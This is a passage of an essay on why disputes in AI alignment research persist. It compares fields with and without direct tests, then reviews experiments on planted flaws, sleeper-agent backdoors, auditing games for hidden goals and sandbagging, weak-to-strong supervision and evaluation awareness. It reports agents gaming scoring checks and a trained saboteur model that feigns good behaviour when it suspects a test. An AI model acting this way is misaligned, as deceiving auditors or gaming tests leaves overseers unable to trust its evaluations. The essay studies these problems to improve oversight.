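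Someone could do the same with TASTE by having fellows carry out some of the proposals and the ten researchers score the finished work. Most of the misreadings and wrong guesses about techniques ought to disappear, and agreement might rise towards the two-thirds that NeurIPS reviewers reach on finished papers. If agreement stayed near 53% when everyone had the same results, the remaining disagreement would have to come mainly from priorities or from expectations about the target system. To separate those two, each researcher could say beforehand what evidence about future AIs would reverse their ranking. If no such evidence would reverse it, the researcher is disagreeing about priorities.

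## How research disputes end in fields with fast, slow or no direct tests

Machine-learning reviewers often disagree about a paper, but within a few years other researchers have usually tried the method and either kept it or dropped it. Some fields wait much longer for such results, and others may never get them. If disputes last because researchers lack a direct test, they should end sooner in fields that have one. This section compares fields by whether researchers can test the thing they care about, how long the result takes, what proxy they use in the meantime, and whether anyone has checked that proxy against the real thing.

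### Image recognition and mathematics

Researchers argued for decades about whether neural networks were a good way to make computers recognise objects, and by the 2000s most thought they were not. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) quotes three pioneers of the approach, who recalled that the mainstream had largely abandoned the kind of network best suited to images until 2012.

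An annual contest called the ImageNet challenge changed their minds. Each team trained a program on the same set of about 1.2 million photographs, which people had sorted into 1,000 categories. The organisers then tested each program on new photographs, allowing it five guesses at the category of each one. A program's top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

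In the first two years of the ImageNet contest, the winning error was 28.2% and then 25.8%, and nobody entered a deep neural network. Three researchers from the University of Toronto entered one in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports an error of 16.4% for their team, against 26.2% for the next team. Most entrants used neural networks in 2013, and almost every team did in 2014, when the best error fell to 6.7%. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the best error fell to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained person, and to 2.25% in 2017. The organisers then retired that part of the contest.

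So a clear result largely ended a long dispute within two years. But neural networks had won contests before, and few people had changed their minds. Dotan and Milli point out that a team led by Jürgen Schmidhuber used neural networks to win four computer-vision competitions between May 2011 and September 2012, just before the ImageNet result.

ImageNet was far larger than earlier contests. Its main predecessor had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010. Because of ImageNet's size, many researchers believed that a program that did well on it could recognise images in general. But when the collection first appeared in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object before managing one. Dotan and Milli argue that people who accepted the contest's result also had to accept plentiful data and computing power, the conditions in which neural networks do best, as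 fair conditions for a comparison. They conclude that researchers can't compare approaches from a neutral position. This seems a little too strong for ImageNet, since older methods had won the same contest twice before losing it by almost ten points.

ImageNet was also a proxy. In a 2019 paper that Dotan and Milli quote, Simon Kornblith and his co-authors complained that nobody had systematically tested whether models that do better on ImageNet also do better on other visual tasks. They compared networks on twelve other image datasets and found a strong correlation. Relying on ImageNet had been a good choice, but the field had made it seven years before anyone checked.

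In mathematics, a proof is the direct test, but some proofs are too long for people to check with confidence. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the journal's referees said they were 99% certain that it was correct but couldn't certify all of it. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the proof in a form that a computer could check step by step.

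Some disputes about proofs last even longer. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki released a proposed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Six years later, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix identified a step that they thought didn't follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him, and the disagreement continued after a journal published the proof in 2021. AI models add to the difficulty because they can write convincing proofs that are false, as Bowkis and colleagues note. Computer checking can remove this kind of doubt if someone can write out every step, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem was worth years of their time.

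### Drugs that passed the proxy test

Drug developers can directly test whether a drug helps people, but doing so takes years and puts patients at risk. Meanwhile, they often rely on a *surrogate measure*, something easier to observe that they expect to change along with patients' health.

Many people who have had a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats well, and doctors were prescribing them before anyone had tested whether patients who took them lived longer.

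The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) supplied that test. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, describes the design. Enrolment began at 27 centres in June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient a drug, and only patients whose extra beats responded, which was the proxy test, went on to the main comparison. Investigators then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

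According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989, less than two years after the trial began. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that patients with few or no symptoms should not take either drug after a heart attack, even though the drugs may suppress the extra beats at first.

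An individual doctor could hardly have discovered this harm from experience, because detecting it required a comparison with untreated patients. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 50 such patients would see about four deaths in ten months on the drugs and about two without them. Some patients die after heart attacks anyway, and the drugs would have made the patients' heart recordings look better.

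Even this result didn't settle the general idea, because nobody knew why the drugs were killing people and another drug might still have suppressed the extra beats safely. The investigators continued with moricizine and, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains, changed the rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious heart-rhythm problems. They stopped the moricizine part in August 1991, again because too many patients had died. Settling the question took about four years and two clear results, and it was much narrower than the questions that divide alignment researchers.

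### A better screen or more compounds

CAST checked one surrogate against patient outcomes, but most tests used to find new drugs never get such a check. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Bosley calculated how much this matters.

They imagine a large set of candidate compounds. Each has a score on a screen, such as how strongly it binds to a protein in a dish, and a true value, which is how well it would do in people. The screen's *predictive validity* is the correlation between the two. At 1, the screen ranks compounds exactly as human results would, and at 0 its scores give no information about those results. Developers take only the highest-scoring compounds forward, so they can be more selective when they test more compounds.

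The table applies this model to one case, in which 1% of all compounds would succeed in people.

| Compounds tested for each one chosen | Correlation with results in people | Share of chosen compounds that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 35% |

Scannell and Bosley find that raising the correlation between a screen's scores and clinical outcomes by 0.1 outweighs a tenfold increase in testing over much of the range they consider, and can sometimes offset a hundredfold one. With a weak screen, the top scores mostly reflect quirks of the screen, so testing more compounds turns up more extreme examples of those quirks.

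Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a 0.1 difference in a screen's predictive validity small or impossible to measure. Managers can easily count compounds, but they can usually only guess at predictive validity. Measuring it well would require screening many compounds and then giving all of them to people. Once a disease has good treatments, companies also have less reason to find out which of their screens were right.

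So developers usually check one proxy against the next. They judge a test in a dish by what happens in animals, and the animal study by what happens in a trial. The dish test and the animal study can agree closely and both be wrong about people. In Scannell and Bosley's model, adding a second screen can lower the share of good choices if it largely repeats the first and correlates poorly with results in people. The ten imagined papers that share one theory of an AI agent's behaviour could mislead in the same way.

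If similar arithmetic holds in alignment, researchers would gain more from a slightly better stand-in for future systems than from many more experiments on current ones. The comparison is loose, because drug developers look for rare successes among thousands of candidates, whereas alignment researchers have a modest number of methods and want to know whether any of them is safe. But both groups can easily produce more proxy results and have trouble finding out how well those results predict real outcomes.

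Scannell and Bosley advise experienced scientists to trust their own judgment of which screens are valid, even if that means testing a tenth as many compounds. That advice is harder to accept because Kahneman and Klein found that people need quick, clear feedback to develop reliable intuitions, and such feedback is scarce in drug discovery. Scannell and Bosley's stronger suggestion is to run drugs with known effects in people through the screens and see which screens rank them correctly. In their 2022 follow-up, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues compare the search for drugs to looking for oases in a desert, where a screen that doesn't track benefit to people will probably send the searchers the wrong way.

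The calculation came out of an attempt to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory tools improved enormously. Scannell and Bosley's hypothesis is that good screens lead to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases with poor screens. Something similar may happen with disputes. If researchers quickly settle the questions they can test, the ones still open will mostly be those with weak proxies, and a field making steady progress can look stuck to anyone who counts only its unsettled disputes.

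### Codes that have to survive a computer nobody has built

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one big enough, but cryptographers want replacements ready before somebody does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a public competition for them since 2016. Researchers submit schemes, and other researchers try to break them with mathematics and ordinary computers.

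One entrant, SIKE, grew out of a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to the fourth round. Less than four weeks later, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover its secret keys. Their first program took about an hour on a single processor core to break the version with the lowest security level, and a later program took about ten minutes. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the stronger versions.

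In a 2023 talk with the same title as their paper, Castryck and Decru listed the previously known attacks. The best general attack using an ordinary computer took a number of steps that grew with the fourth root of a large prime number in the scheme. In the smallest version, that prime has 434 binary digits, so the attack would take more than 10^32 steps, while a processor core does roughly 10^13 in an hour. The new attack used a geometric theorem from 1997 and extra information that the two parties send each other in every exchange, both of which had been available to cryptographers for eleven years.

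After that, there was very little to argue about, because anyone could run the program. Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC*, a repost of a press report, quotes Jao himself calling the weakness "clearly a major blow to SIKE". It adds that the attack did not affect four schemes that NIST had already selected, which use different mathematics.

Cryptographers can therefore prove a scheme unsafe by breaking it with an ordinary computer, but they can't prove one safe by failing to break it. Confidence can grow with the number and skill of the people who have tried, but SIKE also survived for years before it was broken. In the earlier example of researchers A and B, too, failures ended the dispute and successes left it open.

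Cryptographers have an advantage over alignment researchers, though. Physicists can describe in exact mathematical terms what a quantum computer could do, so cryptographers can calculate how long a known quantum method would take on a machine that doesn't exist. They can't rule out that someone will discover a better method. Nobody has a comparable description of what an AI more capable than people could do.

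### Bombs and strings

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. Its weapons laboratories still have to judge whether the warheads would work. They take some apart to look for signs of ageing, run experiments on materials and components, and simulate explosions on supercomputers. They check the simulations against measurements from the old tests.

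Nuclear weapons laboratories used to test warheads directly by exploding them, but no longer do. Unlike most drug screens, the proxy tests they use now have a long record of comparison with direct tests. But that record covers only the designs that the laboratories exploded, and experts disagreed in the 2000s when the US government proposed a replacement warhead that it wouldn't test. Supporters argued that engineers could stay close to tested designs and leave wider margins for error. Opponents thought it foolish to exchange weapons that had worked for one that nobody had tried. Like alignment researchers, the two sides disagreed about whether test results would carry over to a new system, but the gap between the old and new warheads was much smaller than the gap between current AI models and a superintelligence. Congress cut the funding, and the programme ended without settling the technical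 question.

String theorists have even less evidence to work with. They propose that matter is made of tiny vibrating strings, an idea that would unite gravity and quantum mechanics in one theory. If the strings are as small as most theorists expect, a direct test would need roughly 10^15 times the energy of the largest particle collider.

The philosopher Richard Dawid argued in his 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* that physicists can still have reasons to trust string theory. His reasons were that physicists have looked hard for alternatives and found none, that the theory has explained things nobody designed it to explain, and that earlier theories accepted for similar reasons, above all the Standard Model of particle physics, later passed their tests.

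George Ellis and Joseph Silk objected in *Nature* in 2014 that physicists who loosen the demand for testability damage science and make it harder for the public to tell it from speculation. Dawid answers that non-experimental reasons can raise confidence in a theory but don't replace experiments. That seems right, though it leaves open how much confidence they justify. People can check one of these reasons, the appeal to earlier successes, and the record is mixed. Physicists predicted the Higgs particle in 1964 and found it at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012. Many also expected the collider to reveal a family of particles predicted by a theory called supersymmetry, but its first decade of searches found none.

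Ellis and Silk's dispute with Dawid is partly about what should count as evidence. Researchers without a test can easily end up arguing about this instead of the original question, as Ngo and Shah did when they disagreed about whether a research project needs a story of how it will help.

### Does a missing test make disputes last?

These cases partly support the claim that disputes last longer because researchers lack a direct test. Most computer vision researchers changed their approach within two years of the ImageNet result, and cryptographers gave up on SIKE within days of a published attack. String theorists and their critics have argued for decades without a decisive experiment. But a handful of famous disputes can't show how strong the pattern is, since people tend to remember the ones that ended suddenly or never ended.

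Some disputes end without a direct test. NIST selected its first post-quantum schemes before anybody had a quantum computer that could attack them. The entrants had agreed to a procedure with rounds, public attacks and a body to make the decision. Computer-vision researchers accepted a contest as a measure of progress before they knew whether its results would hold elsewhere. In both cases people agreed on how to judge the results, and that was enough for most of them to choose a direction. Congress ended the argument over the replacement warhead by refusing to fund it.

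But a field can agree on a misleading measure. Before CAST, many doctors agreed that suppressing patients' extra heartbeats would help them, and patients died as a result. Alignment researchers could likewise end their disputes by agreeing on a popular set of tests for current models, without being any closer to a method that works on the target system. Long disagreement at least keeps researchers working on several approaches.

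Other disputes continue after results that look clear. Schmidhuber's victories changed few minds, and the idea behind CAST survived the failure of its first two drugs. Scientists' reputations may also delay change, as Max Planck suggested in his remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in the life sciences. They compared the subfields of 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active with similar subfields whose leading figures had lived.

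After a researcher died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while non-collaborators published 8.6% more. Non-collaborators wrote most of the papers to begin with, so after five years their increase had made up for the collaborators' decrease. Most of the growth came from people who entered from other fields. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

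Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own subfield. The effect of a death tended to be smaller where the star's collaborators held influential positions or received much of the subfield's funding, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

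This is evidence that standing and social ties influence what scientists choose to work on, even in a field with many experiments. It is weaker evidence that scientists ignore clear results, because Azoulay and colleagues measured who published in a subfield and did not measure what scientists believed. The paper also notes that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept a revolutionary theory. This suggests that decisive results usually persuade people, and that reputation matters most in ordinary work, where such results are rare. Alignment research has few decisive results and several prominent figures with schools of followers, and these two conditions may reinforce each other in prolonging its disputes.

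### Where alignment fits

Alignment most resembles drug discovery for a disease that no drug has ever treated. Researchers have many proxies that are easy to run, and they can check one against another, for example by comparing a method's results on two generations of models. But they don't yet know any method's effect on the target system, so they can't calibrate their proxies the way Scannell and Bosley recommend.

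The comparison fails because the final test of an AI could do more harm. In CAST, 37 more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, but the investigators could stop the trial and warn other doctors. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a failed test on an AI that can resist correction might leave nobody able to stop it or warn others. A scheming AI would also try to pass the test, a problem the CAST investigators didn't face.

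Post-quantum cryptography is closer to alignment in these respects. Cryptographers also have to prepare for a system that doesn't exist yet, and they expect an intelligent opponent. The alignment theorists' game of builder and breaker resembles cryptographers' practice of publishing schemes for others to attack. But when cryptographers break a scheme, everybody can see that they have the secret key, while an alignment theorist who breaks a method can usually offer only a story about an imagined AI. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the number of ways an AI could misbehave to grow as AIs become more capable, so researchers would have more to check for in each generation.

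Alignment researchers lack the record of past tests on their target systems that would make nuclear laboratories their best model. String theorists also lack a direct test, but they lose little if they are wrong for another fifty years. Alignment researchers may have to choose their methods before the evidence improves.

People who think current AI models are already close to the target would place alignment nearer to image recognition, so the first answer in the last row of the table is disputed.

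| Field | Can researchers test the target? | How long does the verdict take? | What proxy do they use meanwhile? | Has anyone checked the proxy against the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Yes, for any particular task | Days to a year | A shared set of labelled photographs | Yes, but years after the field had adopted it |
| Mathematics | Yes, by checking the proof | Usually months, occasionally decades | Referees' confidence in a long proof | Yes, where a computer has checked every step |
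| Drug development | Yes, in trials on people | Years | Screens, animal studies and surrogate measures | Sometimes, as in CAST, but seldom for early screens |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Only in part, since ordinary computers can break a scheme but not prove it safe | Unknown, and eleven years for the method behind SIKE | Public attacks and calculations about quantum computers | No |
| Nuclear weapons without testing | No, though researchers once could | No verdict while testing is suspended | Simulations and experiments on components | Yes, against past explosions |
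| String theory | Not at energies that physicists can reach | Unknown | Lack of rivals, unexpected explanations and the record of related theories | No |
| AI alignment | Not on AIs that can escape correction | Unknown | Experiments on current models, and theory | Only between generations of weaker models |

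## What experiments on stand-in systems can and cannot show

Alignment researchers can't check their proxies against the target system, but they can build a small version of the problem in which somebody knows the right answer. One group can plant a flaw in a model and ask another group to find it, or hide the correct labels and see how well a model learns without them. Because the answer is known, they can score a method exactly. How well that score predicts the method's performance on the target system depends on what they assumed when they built the small version.

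### Models with a planted flaw

Biologists use fruit flies as model organisms because flies are convenient and enough like the animals they care about. Alignment researchers borrowed the term for an AI model that they have deliberately given a flaw. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, argued for building them. At the time, there was almost no strong evidence for the most worrying stories about AI, in which a dishonest system tricks its training process or the people running it. The researchers wanted to produce such systems in the laboratory and study them. One reader of the post was excited by the idea but doubted that the early examples would be strong evidence of how things would go "in the wild".

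The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The 2024 date stood in for any sign from which a deceptive AI might infer that its developers had stopped checking. They then applied standard safety training and measured how often the models still inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

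This shows that safety training can leave a hidden flaw in place, but not that ordinary training would ever create one, since the researchers put it there on purpose. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger discussed whether sleeper agents are a fair model of an AI that deceives its makers for reasons of its own.

Results on a model organism transfer only if the planted flaw behaves like one that arose by itself. This matters less when a remedy fails, because one model that keeps its flaw is enough to show that the remedy is unreliable. It matters a great deal when a detector succeeds. For example, simple probes later detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, which could mean that hidden flaws are easy to detect or that this way of planting them leaves an obvious mark.

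*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) looked for such marks in small language models trained to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. Some models learned it from chat transcripts that showed the quirk, some from invented documents that described it, and some from pairs of answers in which the preferred answer showed it. In the most realistic version, they worked the quirk into the data from one stage of the model's original training. They adjusted the training until the models in each family showed their quirk about equally often, so that differences in how easily a tool found the quirk would come mostly from how it was planted.

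With one of the tools, an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity), an AI investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. When the imitated model had learned from pairs of answers, the figure was 5.6%. The training method that left the most visible quirk varied with the quirk and between the two base models, so researchers can't apply a standard correction. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between methods aren't due to chance.

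Szablewski and colleagues suspect that many planted flaws are easy to find partly because the training data has an unnatural style, and that a model trained only to imitate another model's ordinary answers doesn't pick up this style. Their models were tiny by current standards and the flaws they planted were harmless, so the same experiment on a large model with a dangerous flaw might come out differently.

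Planting a flaw in a model can also damage the model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. These models kept about 86% of the original model's score for conversation, but only 47% of its score for how natural its written reasoning looked. Both scores recovered significantly when the researchers planted the same rules again using pairs of answers. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into likely next words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 of the quirky models from the *Lottery* experiments, the tool's success also correlated with the model's general knowledge, at 0.76.

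To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues average the flawed model with the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

The flaw keeps its full strength when q is 1 and disappears when q is 0. The aim is to find a value in between that keeps the flaw and leaves everything else close to normal. This assumes that a realistic model organism should resemble the original in every other respect, which seems reasonable for a flaw that enters late in training. It is less clear for a flaw that develops over months of training, because there is no unflawed original to compare with. The *Lottery* tools also generally worked best when a version of the model without the quirk was available for comparison, and developers often have no such version of their most capable models.

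*Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on testing AI models' explanations of their own behaviour, says it is still unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The past year's work has made this problem easier to measure but hasn't solved it. Researchers who report that a tool found a planted flaw now have to say how they planted it, and preferably try several methods of planting.

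### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The model stands in for a future AI with a dangerous goal, and the searchers stand in for the people who would have to decide whether to release it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an influential game with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This was the hidden-goal game whose suspicious documents bothered Google DeepMind's team.

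A later game went badly for the searchers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide what they can do, which could lead developers to underestimate how dangerous they are. The searchers spent up to 160 working hours sorting five models into honest and sandbagging ones, and classified one correctly. After up to 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

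Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had more success with a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two benign versions. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher read the results and identified all five models correctly within two hours.

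The automated auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had found clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage the company. But this evidence was lost in the summary and the average scores, because even the benign versions often behaved oddly. The auditor would have caught all three by itself if they had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less than any of the five versions.

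These saboteurs made no effort to hide, while the team opposing Taylor's searchers designed its models to fool them. That probably explains much of the difference, though the flaws and the rules also differed and both games were small. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from one team of searchers and ten models, including those in a practice game, or tell in which direction their result is misleading. A model trained directly to hide its abilities may be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident. A model that reasons about its own strategy may be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts.

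In a game, the organisers choose how well the model hides. Nobody can choose this for the target system, where the ability to hide may be what matters most.

People can search for a model's hidden behaviour only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to test. The models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to reveal it. The agent talks to a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

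With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best of the 12 additional tools, which uses a helper model to write many opening passages for the examined model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Nearly all of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, on which the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time. The hardest models to examine had learned from demonstrations and had the more effective training against confessing. On these, nine of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

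Two researchers could quote correct figures from the same benchmark and reach opposite conclusions about whether a tool works. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any type of model. But in one easy case, a model that argued against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success rate from one attempt in 16 to eight in 16. Someone who tested them only on that model would have thought them very useful.

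Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their four versions comes closest to the difficulty of auditing future models, so they advise testing tools on many types. In terms of the earlier illustration, this shows that r could plausibly be high or low, but not which it is.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

If people have to supervise AIs that are smarter than they are, some of their instructions and corrections will be wrong. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed an experiment that imitates this situation with two AI models. A small model, standing in for human overseers, labels some examples and makes mistakes. A larger model, standing in for the AI they oversee, learns from those labels. The researchers know the correct labels but don't use them to train the larger model. They hope it will learn the task the labels were meant to teach and not copy the mistakes.

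The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

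In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find better ways to do this. The main task was judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. With the figures in the example, the student would score 64.6% at the researchers' result and 79.4% at the agents'.

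The experiment also bears on research taste. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They did much better when each was assigned a different starting direction, because otherwise most of them drifted towards the same few ideas. Wen and colleagues suggest that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether a field needs taste or just diversity. That may be true where a computer can score hundreds of attempts within days, but it helps little when someone has to choose between two research programmes that will each take five years.

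The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they elicited the model's preferences poorly and don't think the method has a basic flaw.

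The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. On the programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others retrained from many random starting points and kept whichever result happened to score highest, or changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found new ones. People caught the cheating because they could read the agents' work and knew what an honest solution would look like.

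A weak-to-strong result transfers only if the gap between two small models resembles the gap between people and a far more capable AI, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. The student in the experiment had read a lot of human writing, so it may already have known what a good chatbot answer looks like and needed little guidance to produce one. On a question that no person has ever answered, it might have no such knowledge to draw on. A very capable AI might also learn to predict people's mistakes and repeat them, like the dishonest reporter in the Alignment Research Center's story about the vault.

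Nobody could calculate the score for the target system either, since the ceiling depends on correct labels. Wen and colleagues still think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would be very valuable, because people could use it to get trustworthy help on problems that have no score.

### Ten failures with scores attached

The next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), replaced the laboratory puzzle with flaws that existing models have. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten of these flaws, including deception, flattery, power seeking and falling for jailbreaks, in small, publicly available models. A benchmark for each flaw stood in for the flaw itself.

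Chen and colleagues scored each failure on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new training had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. They rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. They used another benchmark, which the agents never saw, to test whether the improvement extended beyond the scored benchmarks. They then ran an audit with Petri, an open-source tool for the kind of automated auditing that reassured Leike.

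For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The improvements also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all the audits. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer test of human judgement, some of the agents started from a person's idea, but this made no difference, with 30 runs of each kind. For problems like this, where a trial takes half an hour of training,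 the starting point seems to matter little, because the agents can soon find out if it was a bad one.

The check on general abilities was also weaker than it sounds. The repaired models did worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. They still passed because the check had so few questions that it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that nothing changed.

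The most ambitious part of the study used a weaker AI to repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a Petri audit of all ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full training, scores 72%.

This comes closer to the situation that worries people than any experiment on small models. But it covers only one step between two models of similar ability, and an AI judge scored the results. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs would survive further training on other tasks. They also warn that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

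### Tests that a model can recognise

All of these experiments rely at some point on the assumption that a model will behave the same way in use as it does in a test. Developers routinely make the same assumption when they test a model before release. They place it in invented situations, some of which give it an opportunity to deceive or do damage, and measure how often it misbehaves.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can make test results a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate in the tests was 0% with that recognition intact and about 8% with it partly suppressed. Neither figure is its rate in ordinary use, because the tests give a model far more temptation than most users do, and suppressing one kind of internal activity may disturb others.

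A simple model shows why the problem spoils comparisons as well as absolute scores. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then

measured rate = rate when the model suspects nothing × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

Suppose two successive models both misbehave 5% of the time when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If the older model recognises 20% of the tests, it will misbehave in 4% of them. If the newer one recognises 80%, it will misbehave in 1%, so it will look four times safer even though it is just as bad when it doesn't suspect a test. Part of the fall in misbehaviour that Jan Leike points to from one Claude model to the next could in principle come from this effect. To rule it out, a tester would need to know how many tests each model recognised.

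That number is hard to obtain. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It studied both whether the models tended to distinguish tests from real use and whether they could. If a model has this ability but rarely shows it, a transcript may contain no sign of it.

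*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest of recent research, reports that researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release found signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity that the model had not expressed. They used a tool that describes this activity in words. Such descriptions can be wrong, so a tester would want other evidence too, such as a change in behaviour when researchers suppress the awareness.

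One of Treutlein's saboteur models showed what a misleading pass on a test would look like. A fictional employee pressed it to release another AI without permission. In its private reasoning, the model noted that its real goal was sabotage and wondered whether the request was a test. It reasoned that refusing might build trust and win it more freedom for sabotage later, and then it refused. A tester who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. The researchers had trained this model to be a saboteur, so the episode doesn't suggest that ordinary models reason this way.

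Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real material. According to the same digest, researchers measure misbehaviour more accurately when they replay conversations from actual use. This works for behaviour common enough to appear in ordinary conversations, but researchers can't replay a real opportunity to seize power, because nobody has recorded one.

### Noticing when a stand-in misleads

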